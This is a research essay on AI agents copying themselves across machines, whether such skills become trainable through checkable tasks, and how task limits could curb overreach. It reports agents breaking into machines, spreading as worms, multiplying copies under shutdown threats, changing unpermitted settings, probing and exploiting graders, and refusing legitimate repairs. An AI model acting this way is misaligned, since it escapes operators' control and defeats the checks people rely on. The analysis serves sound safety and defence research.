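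To test longer chains, the researchers saved the state of a machine on which a copy was working and started the next attack from there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third. If the results at each machine are independent, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed at all three (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

Starting from one prompt on a rented machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three machines in a row, in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes and no human help. The paper reports it as a demonstration and doesn't count failed attempts, so the result doesn't give a success rate. If the model's 33% success rate on the first target applied to each of the three, it would complete such a chain about 4% of the time.

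Some security experts told Live Science that the size of the weights makes replication difficult. One, Watkins, said that replicating a full model is nothing like copying a small worm across a network, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly do it at present because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues agree that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure to run. But their largest package was about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, and the smaller Qwen models need only one data-centre chip. They add that large transfers are routine at companies that run AI models. The traffic might well stand out in an office, but this is much less likely at a company that rents out AI chips, which would also have the hardware an agent needs.

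The researchers acknowledge most of the other objections in their paper. They planted one simple flaw in each web application, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and told the agent which machine to attack. The target had no defenses to detect or block an intruder. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers with suitable chips that an agent can reach and break into, a step they did not test.

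### Spreading through a network

An agent that has to find its own targets is closer to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, describes a worm directed by an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre chip. The team released it into a simulated company network of 33 machines, with no advance information about the network, and let it run for seven days. Over 15 runs, it took control of 23.1 machines on average and started copies of itself on 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps from the start.

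Most of those copies didn't include a language model. A machine without a suitable chip received only the scaffold, which sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, even the machines that were meant to have their own chips used a shared pool, because the researchers had only 30 chips for many simultaneous runs. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed and started both the model and the scaffold in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). That is the figure to compare with Palisade's, though it doesn't cover the break-in.

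The worm also relied much more on its scaffold than the agents in the other studies did. The model kept making mistakes when it installed copies unaided, so the team built tools to install them and left the model to handle any problems. With those tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. Only 44% of its break-in attempts succeeded, but several copies could keep trying the same machine. The worm reached most of the network partly because it had a week to retry.

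Guan and colleagues checked the worm's spread more carefully than is usual, using separate programs to inspect each machine for a running copy. The worm's own records were not reliable evidence of how far it had spread, because it could rewrite its own code and sometimes did.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software that actively defended it. The Toronto team deliberately left out concealment to avoid building something criminals could use, so its results don't show how long the worm would last once somebody noticed it.

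Although the flaws were planted, the team argues that the worm had to work out an attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading when people patch the flaws they exploit. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating memorised attacks. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that standard precautions, such as dividing up a network and isolating infected machines, would still block the worm's routes.

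### Household devices instead of data centres

All of these agents need expensive chips, which limits the machines they could copy themselves to. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the Anthropic study of small models, examined whether cheap household devices could be used instead. None of its three main experiments shows a small model copying itself from one household device to the next.

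In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama 3.1-8B. So the small model did the hardest part of replication, which is setting up on an unfamiliar machine, but it installed another model's weights instead of its own.

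For the second, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so people split the model across the boxes and connected them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the simulated year in *Vending-Bench 2* would take five to eight years to run.

The third experiment tested a simplified chain. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位. Smaller models could do many of the steps but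 couldn't combine them into a complete chain.

However, GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices it was spreading to, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama model on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread unless the Llama copies could have taken over, which the experiment didn't test.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. He objected that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

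The objection about instructions carries little weight, because the experiment tested what the AI can do, not what it tends to do. The other two are stronger, and the researchers acknowledge both. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were unprotected. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Unprotected devices do exist outside the laboratory. *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* (林, 2026) reports that some Android TV boxes leave the factory with the same kind of access open, and that criminals have already used it to spread ordinary malware.

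Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, an estimate they call rough. Even then, an outside server would still be needed unless the small model could run fast enough on the devices to direct the next copy. The smallest models are still far from that level. When Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with a list of three devices it was allowed to control, the model switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list.

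In a further result from Anthropic, Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the models' weights. A population of agents could therefore improve at installation without any training, if the early ones succeed often enough to leave useful notes.

### Which rates are high enough to train on?

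Nearly all of them are, by the formula for mixed groups. The last column below gives the share of sixteen-attempt groups that would contain both successes and failures.

| Result | Success rate | What the researchers supplied | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 14-billion-parameter model | 10% | Access to the target | 81% |
| Fudan, 123-billion-parameter model | 70% | Access to the target | 99.7% |
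| Palisade, Qwen3.5-122B, with refusals | 7% | A named target with a planted flaw | 70% |
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B, without refusals | 33% | A named target with a planted flaw | 99.8% |
| Palisade, Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | 81% | A named target with a planted flaw | 97% |
| Toronto, installing model and scaffold | 69% | Installation tools and a machine already under control | 99.8% |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 reaching all eight devices | 80% | Unprotected devices and an outside server | 97% |

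GLM-5.2's 80% success rate comes from only five trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The conclusion hardly changes across that range, because about half of the groups would still be useful at 96% and nearly all at 38%. GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 85 Palisade runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as 3.5%. A developer could also reward it for partial progress, since Palisade already recorded eight milestones in each run.

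The Palisade and Toronto teams did no fine-tuning, so their results show where training on these tasks could start. In Palisade's tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A group of sixteen attempts would therefore need 8 to 16 machine-hours, which is much more than a maths problem takes but which an AI company could easily supply. The three-machine chain would be a poor place to begin, at one success in a thousand attempts. But a developer could train an agent on each hop separately and join the hops up later, much as Motwani and colleagues did with chains of maths problems.

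Training agents to high success rates would be more useful for some steps than others, because the researchers simplified some steps much more. In all four studies, installing a model and connecting it to a scaffold involved real weights and real software, and most of the obstacles were ones any engineer would meet. An agent that raised its success rate at this step from 33% to 90% would probably keep most of that gain in other settings.

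The break-in rates depend much more on simplifications. Practice on Palisade's applications would make an agent better at attacking unmonitored applications with one simple flaw, but it might not help much against a defended company. The same applies to the Toronto network, although its variety of machines would make memorising a single attack less useful. Anthropic's chain offered hardly any practice at breaking in, because the devices let the agent in.

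No agent in these studies had to pay for a machine or keep a copy running while an investigator searched for it, so the experiments give no success rate for either task. A developer who wanted to train those skills would still have to find out whether current models ever succeed at them.

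## Do these skills improve because they are checkable, or because models improve at everything?

Models improved greatly on replication tests between 2023 and 2025, and a program can check most of the end states in those tests. But over the same period, models also improved at work that has little to do with replication and is much harder to check.

These skills may be improving because they are checkable, which lets developers train models directly on tasks with clear end states. If so, steps that a program can check well should improve first, and skills without a checker should lag even when they are no harder. Alternatively, the skills may be improving because bigger models, better data and better scaffolds raise performance on nearly everything. In that case, replication scores should follow general agent scores, and the method of checking should make little difference.

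These explanations overlap, because practice on checkable tasks such as coding may be part of what makes models better in general. A developer that never built a replication environment could still make a model better at replicating by training it on other checkable tasks. The explanations differ in whether a skill needs its own checker to improve quickly.

### Easier to check, or just easier?

On *RepliBench*, models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. This is weak evidence that checkability matters, because the tasks they struggled with are also longer and harder. The identity check also counts against that explanation, since every model failed it even though its result is a single, easily verified field in a database.

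Comparing tasks that take people equally long helps less than you might expect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Beyond that, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours therefore adds much more difficulty than one from three minutes to 30.

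Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a model does worse on one replication step than on another of equal length, that could easily be chance.

Another approach is to compare progress on replication with progress on software tasks. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the AI Security Institute's software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%, while scores on the replication tests rose from about 5% to 60%. General improvement would produce this pattern, but so would checkability, because programs can check software tasks too.

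The institute's biology results are more informative. In late 2024, models began to write feasible instructions for complex laboratory procedures. The only conclusive way to check such instructions is to follow them in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. So at least one skill that is hard to check was improving during the same two years.

### Progress in other domains

A low score may just mean a task is hard. The checkability explanation is about how fast skills improve, so growth rates are a better test of it than scores at a single point in time.

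METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated 50% time horizons and their growth rates for several kinds of work. In software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. OSWorld's developers had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark. Models may therefore have been behind partly because they clicked inaccurately, which is unrelated to whether the results can be checked. METR offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, and notes that it might not explain the low scores on WebArena, another computer-use benchmark.

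Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Over two years, that multiplies performance by 2.3, whereas doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. Self-driving was also the only domain in which METR used data from real use instead of a benchmark. This suggests that checkability matters, but the evidence comes from one product, and driving differs from office work in many other ways.

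The comparison shows that checkable domains can differ widely. But like Wei's record of solved benchmarks, it includes few tasks that are hard to check. METR points out that nearly all benchmarks use tasks that are easy to mark, which also makes them easy to train on.

METR's update of November 2026 started to fill this gap by adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

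In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is widening. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

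If checkability explains the improvement, the gap should widen, but four months is a short time to measure growth in such a noisy quantity. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Errors of a factor of two in either direction were already normal for earlier estimates. If horizons double every four months, the growth Naam looks for is no larger than the usual error. Internal work is also messier than benchmarks and needs more background knowledge, so something other than checkability may explain the gap.

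### The same code, checked in two ways

A better test would keep the task fixed and change only the standard. METR (2026) came close to this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, scored by automated tests. METR asked maintainers of those projects whether they would accept AI-written fixes. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. According to a summary on daily.dev, four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes, and their reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code.

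Maintainers require nearly everything the tests check and more, so their acceptance rate would be lower than the test pass rate however the models had learned. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would. The gap therefore doesn't show that models learned the part a program can check and neglected the rest. Comparing how fast the two rates rise would be better evidence. METR found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, which favours checkability, though it considers this its weaker finding.

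### Freelance work judged by people

The strongest evidence that a skill can improve quickly without an automatic check on the whole job comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animated advertisements and architectural plans. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. People compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring guides, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

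In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name in November.

Better models don't account for all of the improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the mid-2026 agents had a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But the setup doesn't explain all of it either, since Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with a similar setup, though on a third of Fable 5's default budget.

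Anthropic's results also allow a comparison between two successive models on different kinds of work:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (people judge) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research at a command line) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 |
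| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, scored with a rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 |

The Remote Labor Index rose more than the coding benchmarks, which should not have happened if a skill needed its own checker to improve. The other test of professional work, however, rose least. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, and two models are a small sample, but these results show no sign that checkable work consistently improved more.

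The models may still have learned from automatic checks on parts of each job. A developer can have people judge the finished advertisement and still train on whether the video file plays or the code behind it runs. But the index shows that progress can be fast without an automatic test for the whole job. So the difficulty of scoring skills like running a real business or evading shutdown for a long time is a poor reason to expect them to stay weak.

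The index doesn't cover the aspects of replication that are hardest to check. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Earning money and hiding from investigators both have these two features. Rapid progress on the index is therefore much better evidence about work that someone can judge on delivery than about earning money or hiding.

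Results on the index also weaken the argument that persistence lags because persistence tasks take longer. Models did as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better. They could finish digital art in minutes that takes people hours, but they couldn't transcribe music. Task length predicts difficulty well in coding, but in other fields you have to measure difficulty separately.

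Some evidence also complicates the explanation that models improve at everything. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability. A high general score evidently leaves much uncertain about what a model can do in a particular job.

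### Language models as graders

A language model can also check the finished work, which could make many more tasks suitable for training. The AI Security Institute used models to score its laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and confirmed some of the scores by carrying out the procedures in a real laboratory.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an agent that opened the files and inspected them. It adjusted the judge to match people's overall verdict on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones:

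| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, 11.65 of its 17.9 points for GPT-5.5 would still be mistakes.

Such a judge may still be useful for training. In this best case, it accepts every good piece of work by GPT-5.5 and only about one in eight bad ones (11.65 ÷ 93.75). Good attempts would earn more reward on average, so training would start in the right direction. But bad work is so common that it would receive about two-thirds of the rewards. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out over many attempts, but if the same trick fooled it every time, the model would learn the trick.

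GPT-5.5 had already found a shortcut when asked for a realistic picture of a bathroom design. It made a good-looking image with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge must open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But training requires ranking several attempts by one model at the same task, and those attempts may be much more alike than the work of a strong model and a weak one.

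As models improve, they will probably become better graders too. More general ability would then make more tasks checkable, and the two explanations would become harder to tell apart. Better grading will help less with skills for which graders are hard to calibrate. A developer can calibrate a grader of laboratory instructions by running a few experiments, but calibrating a grader of shutdown evasion would require a real investigation.

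### Checking defensive work

Defenders can also train models on checkable tasks. When an agent reports a security flaw, a program can often confirm it immediately by showing that the software misbehaves. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering publicly catalogued flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

Fixing a flaw is only partly checkable. A program can confirm that the flaw is gone and that the software still passes its tests, but the maintainers then have to accept the fix and every user has to install it. METR's study found that maintainers would reject about half the passing fixes for ordinary software problems. If they are as demanding about security, they would reject a similar share of security fixes. Even perfect fixes would have to wait for review. If agents send a project 100 good fixes a week and its maintainers can review 20, the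 backlog grows by 80 a week.

Hunting for rogue copies is also only partly checkable, because a program can confirm that an agent has found a copy but not that none remain. For practice, defenders can get around this by hiding a known number of harmless copies on their own network. Detection may therefore be about as trainable as intrusion. Persuading a company to switch off a machine that its customers are using is much harder to practise.

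If checkability drives progress, attackers and defenders should both get better at finding flaws, while getting fixes accepted should improve more slowly. General ability would help agents write fixes that maintainers want, but it would not make users install them sooner, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing released models can't settle the matter, because outsiders rarely know what developers trained them on. A researcher could instead take an open-weight model and decide at random which skills get a checker:

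1. Collect many families of ordinary computer work that a program could check, such as moving a database or repairing a failed service. Nobody needs to train a model to replicate.
2. Measure the model's starting success rate on each family, and sort the families into sets of three with similar rates. This avoids relying on human time as a measure of difficulty.
3. In each set, randomly assign one family to training with a program as checker, one to training with a language model as grader, and one to no training.
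4. Train a single model on the first two kinds together.
5. Have people judge new tasks from all the families, without knowing which family got which treatment.

The benefit of having a checker is then

gain on families with a program checker − gain on families with no training

Suppose the success rate starts at 10% in every task family. If it rises to 50% in families trained with a checker and to 15% in untrained families, only 5 of the 40 points came from general improvement, and skills mostly need their own checker. If the untrained families reach 45%, having a checker makes little difference. Results from the families graded by a language model would show how well such graders can replace a checking program.

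People would have to judge a lot of work, because reliably telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes about 300 independent tasks per group. Each of the three groups would need more tasks than the whole Remote Labor Index has projects. The result would also apply most directly to work that somebody can check on the day it is finished. To learn about skills such as persistence, the researcher would have to add tasks whose outcomes take months to appear.

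## Does training agents on cloud and infrastructure work also teach them to replicate?

Companies want agents that can look after their servers, so developers train agents for that work, and much of it resembles replication.

Suppose a shop wants a second copy of its customer-service chatbot because the first can't keep up. An engineer creates a server, copies the software and the chatbot's weights onto it, and starts the model. They also set the model to restart after a crash and keep the bill under a monthly limit. An agent replicating itself would take much the same steps with its own weights.

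| Infrastructure job | Closest step of replication | What the job leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Create a server | Renting a computer | Opening the account, because the employer has one |
| Install software and serve a model | Starting a working copy | Almost nothing |
| Copy data between machines | Obtaining the weights | Getting past security |
| Restart failed services | Persistence | People trying to switch the service off |
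| Stay within a budget | Paying for computers | Earning the money |
| None | Passing an identity check | Everything |
| None | Breaking into machines | Everything |
| None | Hiding from investigators | Everything (good engineers keep records of what they did) |

Cloud and infrastructure work overlaps most with replication in installing a model on a new machine. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved most over Opus 4 on this step in Palisade's tests.

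How much infrastructure training helps an agent replicate depends on whether a person handles the other steps. Suppose replication takes three infrastructure steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and an identity check with a 10% chance. The agent completes all four about 2% of the time (0.6³ × 0.1). Training that raises each infrastructure step to 90% raises the total to about 7%, and further infrastructure training could not raise it above 10%. But if a person opens the account, so that the agent doesn't face the identity check, the same training raises the total from 22% to 73%.

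The overlap also means that safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents were asked to repair broken online services. Some models occasionally refused on cybersecurity grounds, although nobody had asked them to attack anything. Trying again usually solved the problem.

### The environments developers can use

Most published training sets consist of command-line tasks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) argues that existing collections, which have hundreds of tasks at most, are far too small for reinforcement learning, and presents a way to generate new tasks automatically.

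In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) build tasks from questions that people have asked on sites such as Stack Overflow. A language model turns each question into a task with a starting state, instructions, a checker and a worked solution. They keep the task only if the checker fails an agent that does nothing and passes the worked solution. About 36% of their 4,567 tasks are system administration. In one example, the agent must install, configure and start a web server on a given port. A model with 8 billion parameters passed one of that task's eight tests before training and all eight afterwards.

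*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these sets, with 13,565 tasks spread evenly over nine fields. One field is security, and the generator wrote some of its tasks for a "red-team operator", someone who attacks systems to test them. A general command-line collection can therefore include some practice at skills that ordinary engineering work doesn't use.

Automatic generation produces many bad checks. Before repairs, a language model judged that 76% of the Tmax tasks had checks too weak to require the right solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on an easier version of Terminal-Bench from 59.8% to 65.6%.

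Collections that cover whole systems are much smaller because they are harder to build. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building, monitoring, repairing and testing software. Reproducing a single building or monitoring problem often took an expert more than ten hours. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of virtual machines and real hardware for jobs such as recovering a crashed machine or setting up shared storage. *Incident-Arena* gives an agent an hour to repair a running application, such as a copy of a workplace chat service with 45 component services, while simulated users keep sending requests to the application.

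| Collection | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4,567 | Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 3.1% to 10.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Training raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Over 700 | The best agent solved 52% of building tasks and 21% of monitoring tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 | The best agent did everything right in 78% of attempts |
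| Fu and colleagues | 20 | The best agent passed 64% of attempts |

Another benchmark, ITBench, has 94 scenarios, 42 of them about keeping services running. According to Fu and colleagues, ITBench counts a problem as solved when the alert clears, which doesn't show whether the repair will last.

The last three collections in the table are tests, but a developer could train on them. *SETA* and *Incident-Arena* use versions of the same task format, Harbor. *Incident-Arena*'s twenty tasks are too few for much training, but it designs its faults so that each can produce many variants.

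AI companies may have far larger private collections. In a newsletter from Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This spending had only been discussed, and it would cover many kinds of work. But if a task takes ten hours of expert time at $200 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 tasks.

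### Does the practice carry over?

Kinniment and colleagues expected in 2023 that fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents even if it wasn't aimed at replication. Later experiments show that training agents on command-line tasks improves some other skills.

After training on the Tmax tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 55% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 46%, and 93% on problems from the AIME, a school maths contest, up from 72%. The model could use a command line for the maths too, and Ivison and colleagues found that it had learned to do so for geometry problems. It also improved by at least eight points in each of three scaffolds that it hadn't trained with.

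Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern. They gave their model four attempts at each of 15 tasks that involve compiling real software. Before training it solved one, and after training it solved six. Its score on translating programs from one language to another rose from 15% to 24%. Training on even less practical material can transfer to other tasks. After He and colleagues trained a model on generated puzzles, its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 82% to 91%.

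None of these three studies measured replication, but setting up a model on a second machine is much closer to the training tasks than geometry is. It would be surprising if command-line practice helped with geometry but not with installation. It is much harder to guess whether the practice would help with identity checks or hiding, which resemble neither the training tasks nor geometry.

The case for transfer is also weaker for stronger models, which have little improvement to carry over if training barely helps them on the kind of task they practise. Training on the Tmax tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by only 0.3 points, from 43.6% to 43.9%. Training on the SETA tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 40% to 43% on the earlier version of the benchmark, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points.

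Models can still improve from a score of around 40%. The model in *T1* started at about that score and gained 20 points, though its training used a finer reward and began with a stage of imitation. A strong model may need harder tasks than those in these public sets.

### Could developers leave the tasks out?

One reply is that any capable engineer has the same skills. System administrators create servers and install software every day, and nobody considers that ability dangerous in itself.

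The comparison is incomplete because an AI agent, unlike a human engineer, could use a server it sets up to run another copy of itself. But the reply is right about the drawbacks of leaving these tasks out. An agent that can't install software or restart a service is of little use to a company that runs computers, and excluding system administration alone would remove over a third of *SETA*.

Leaving the tasks out might not achieve much either. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model separately on 13 collections. Training on SWE-Smith, which consists almost entirely of software engineering tasks and isn't aimed at Terminal-Bench, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 27.3%. Training on the Tmax tasks raised it to 29.6%. So training almost entirely on software engineering produced about three-quarters of the gain that the Tmax tasks did, and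 the 2.3-point difference is within the margin of error.

This result comes from only one small model, and Terminal-Bench contains some software engineering. But it suggests that a developer who kept the coding tasks would keep much of the command-line skill, because coding tasks can also involve command-line work. For example, the training mix that Senghaas and colleagues used for INTELLECT-3 has no cloud administration, but its software engineering tasks let the model run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns.

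A developer could instead leave out only the tasks in which an agent installs a language model. That would remove the closest match to replication and affect most customers very little. It would affect AI companies more, because they want agents to do research that includes running models. The agent would still practise installing other server software, which involves many of the same problems.

### When the agent is the service

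If developers can't easily keep agents from learning to replicate, how agents use the skill matters more. In some infrastructure jobs, an agent is right to copy itself.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gave 21 model versions such a job. The researchers told each agent that it was a service running on a cluster of machines, that it was receiving too many requests, and that it must bring its load back to a healthy level. The instructions didn't mention copying. The agent could solve the problem by starting two more copies of its service, and the researchers counted how often it started more than two, over ten runs per model.

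Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two copies in every run. Qwen2.5-72B exceeded the limit of two every time and averaged 6.6 copies. GPT-4o exceeded it in only one of its ten runs, but it must have made at least 20 copies in that run, since it made 38 in total and no more than two in any of the other nine.

The researchers also ran the test that Liu and colleagues reported, in which an automated process keeps shutting the agent's copies down. Several models behaved very differently there:

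| Model | Runs with too many copies: heavy load | Runs with too many copies: shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. An agent that started three copies instead of two counted as overusing resources, but a cautious engineer might also add spare capacity. Nobody told the agents how many copies they could have or charged them for extra ones. Under the shutdown threat, the process kept removing copies, which is an ordinary reason to start more.

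The copying was also very easy, since an agent facing heavy load only had to type one command for the cluster to start another instance of a service that somebody had already set up. The closed models, including Claude and GPT-4o, ran on their developers' servers throughout, so they didn't copy their own weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can replicate. It is better evidence that some models use far more resources than a job needs, and that a model's restraint in one job poorly predicts its restraint in another.

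The researchers then added a rule that the agent must not consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. This made the job nearly impossible to do properly, so the right response was to stop. Under this rule, o4-mini made copies in 20% of runs, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making them. The paper's text reports perfect compliance by the Claude models in general, but its results show that Claude Sonnet 4 still made two copies in every run. When the researchers also threatened to shut down an agent that failed, o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30%. That is one extra run out of ten, which is very weak evidence that the threat had any effect.

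No model was trained on these jobs, but training might reinforce taking too much, even if nobody intended it. If a checker tests only whether the load is healthy, an agent with seven copies gets the same reward as an agent with two. The agent with seven may even do better on average, because extra copies make a healthy load more likely.

### Putting limits into the tasks

For the load-balancing job, the developer could fail any run that makes more copies than a stated limit, since the number of copies is as easy to check as the load.

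*Incident-Arena* already applies limits of this kind. A run passes only if the service works properly for three minutes after the agent finishes and the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original fault. Protected data must also be intact, and the agent must have changed only what the task allowed. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent had changed a setting it wasn't permitted to change, often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. Training against this checker would make such changes less likely, since runs that include them would get no reward.

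Limits needn't make an agent much less useful. In *Incident-Arena*, runs that included every action in the reference solution passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes and 53% when it did. Harder situations may have prompted more changes, so this doesn't prove that restraint helped. But agents often undid their own successful repairs by making more changes.

Developers could also reward agents for cleaning up. Gao and colleagues found that agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether a repair worked and 80.9% on whether it lasted, but only 38.9% on cleanup, such as removing leftovers from a deployment. An agent trained only on the first two kinds of check isn't rewarded for removing what it creates. Leftover servers also make it harder for a company to notice an unauthorized one.

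Limits work only if agents can't get around them. In an earlier version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. If a run like that passes during training, the algorithm reinforces the intrusion along with the repair. Gao and colleagues had a language model review 16,511 recorded commands, and it flagged 27 as risky, including attempts to probe the grading system. Even if each came from a different run, that would be only about 4% of the 648 scheduled attempts. But training can make rare behaviour common if it earns a reward.

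These limits mostly affect propensity, since an agent that has learned to stay within its permissions still knows how to start a server.

### Rewarding an agent for asking

People often give vague instructions, such as "clean up the old servers", without saying which ones are old. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Fu et al., 2026) tests whether agents act on the wrong target or go further than the user intended when an instruction leaves something out. It reports that the agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

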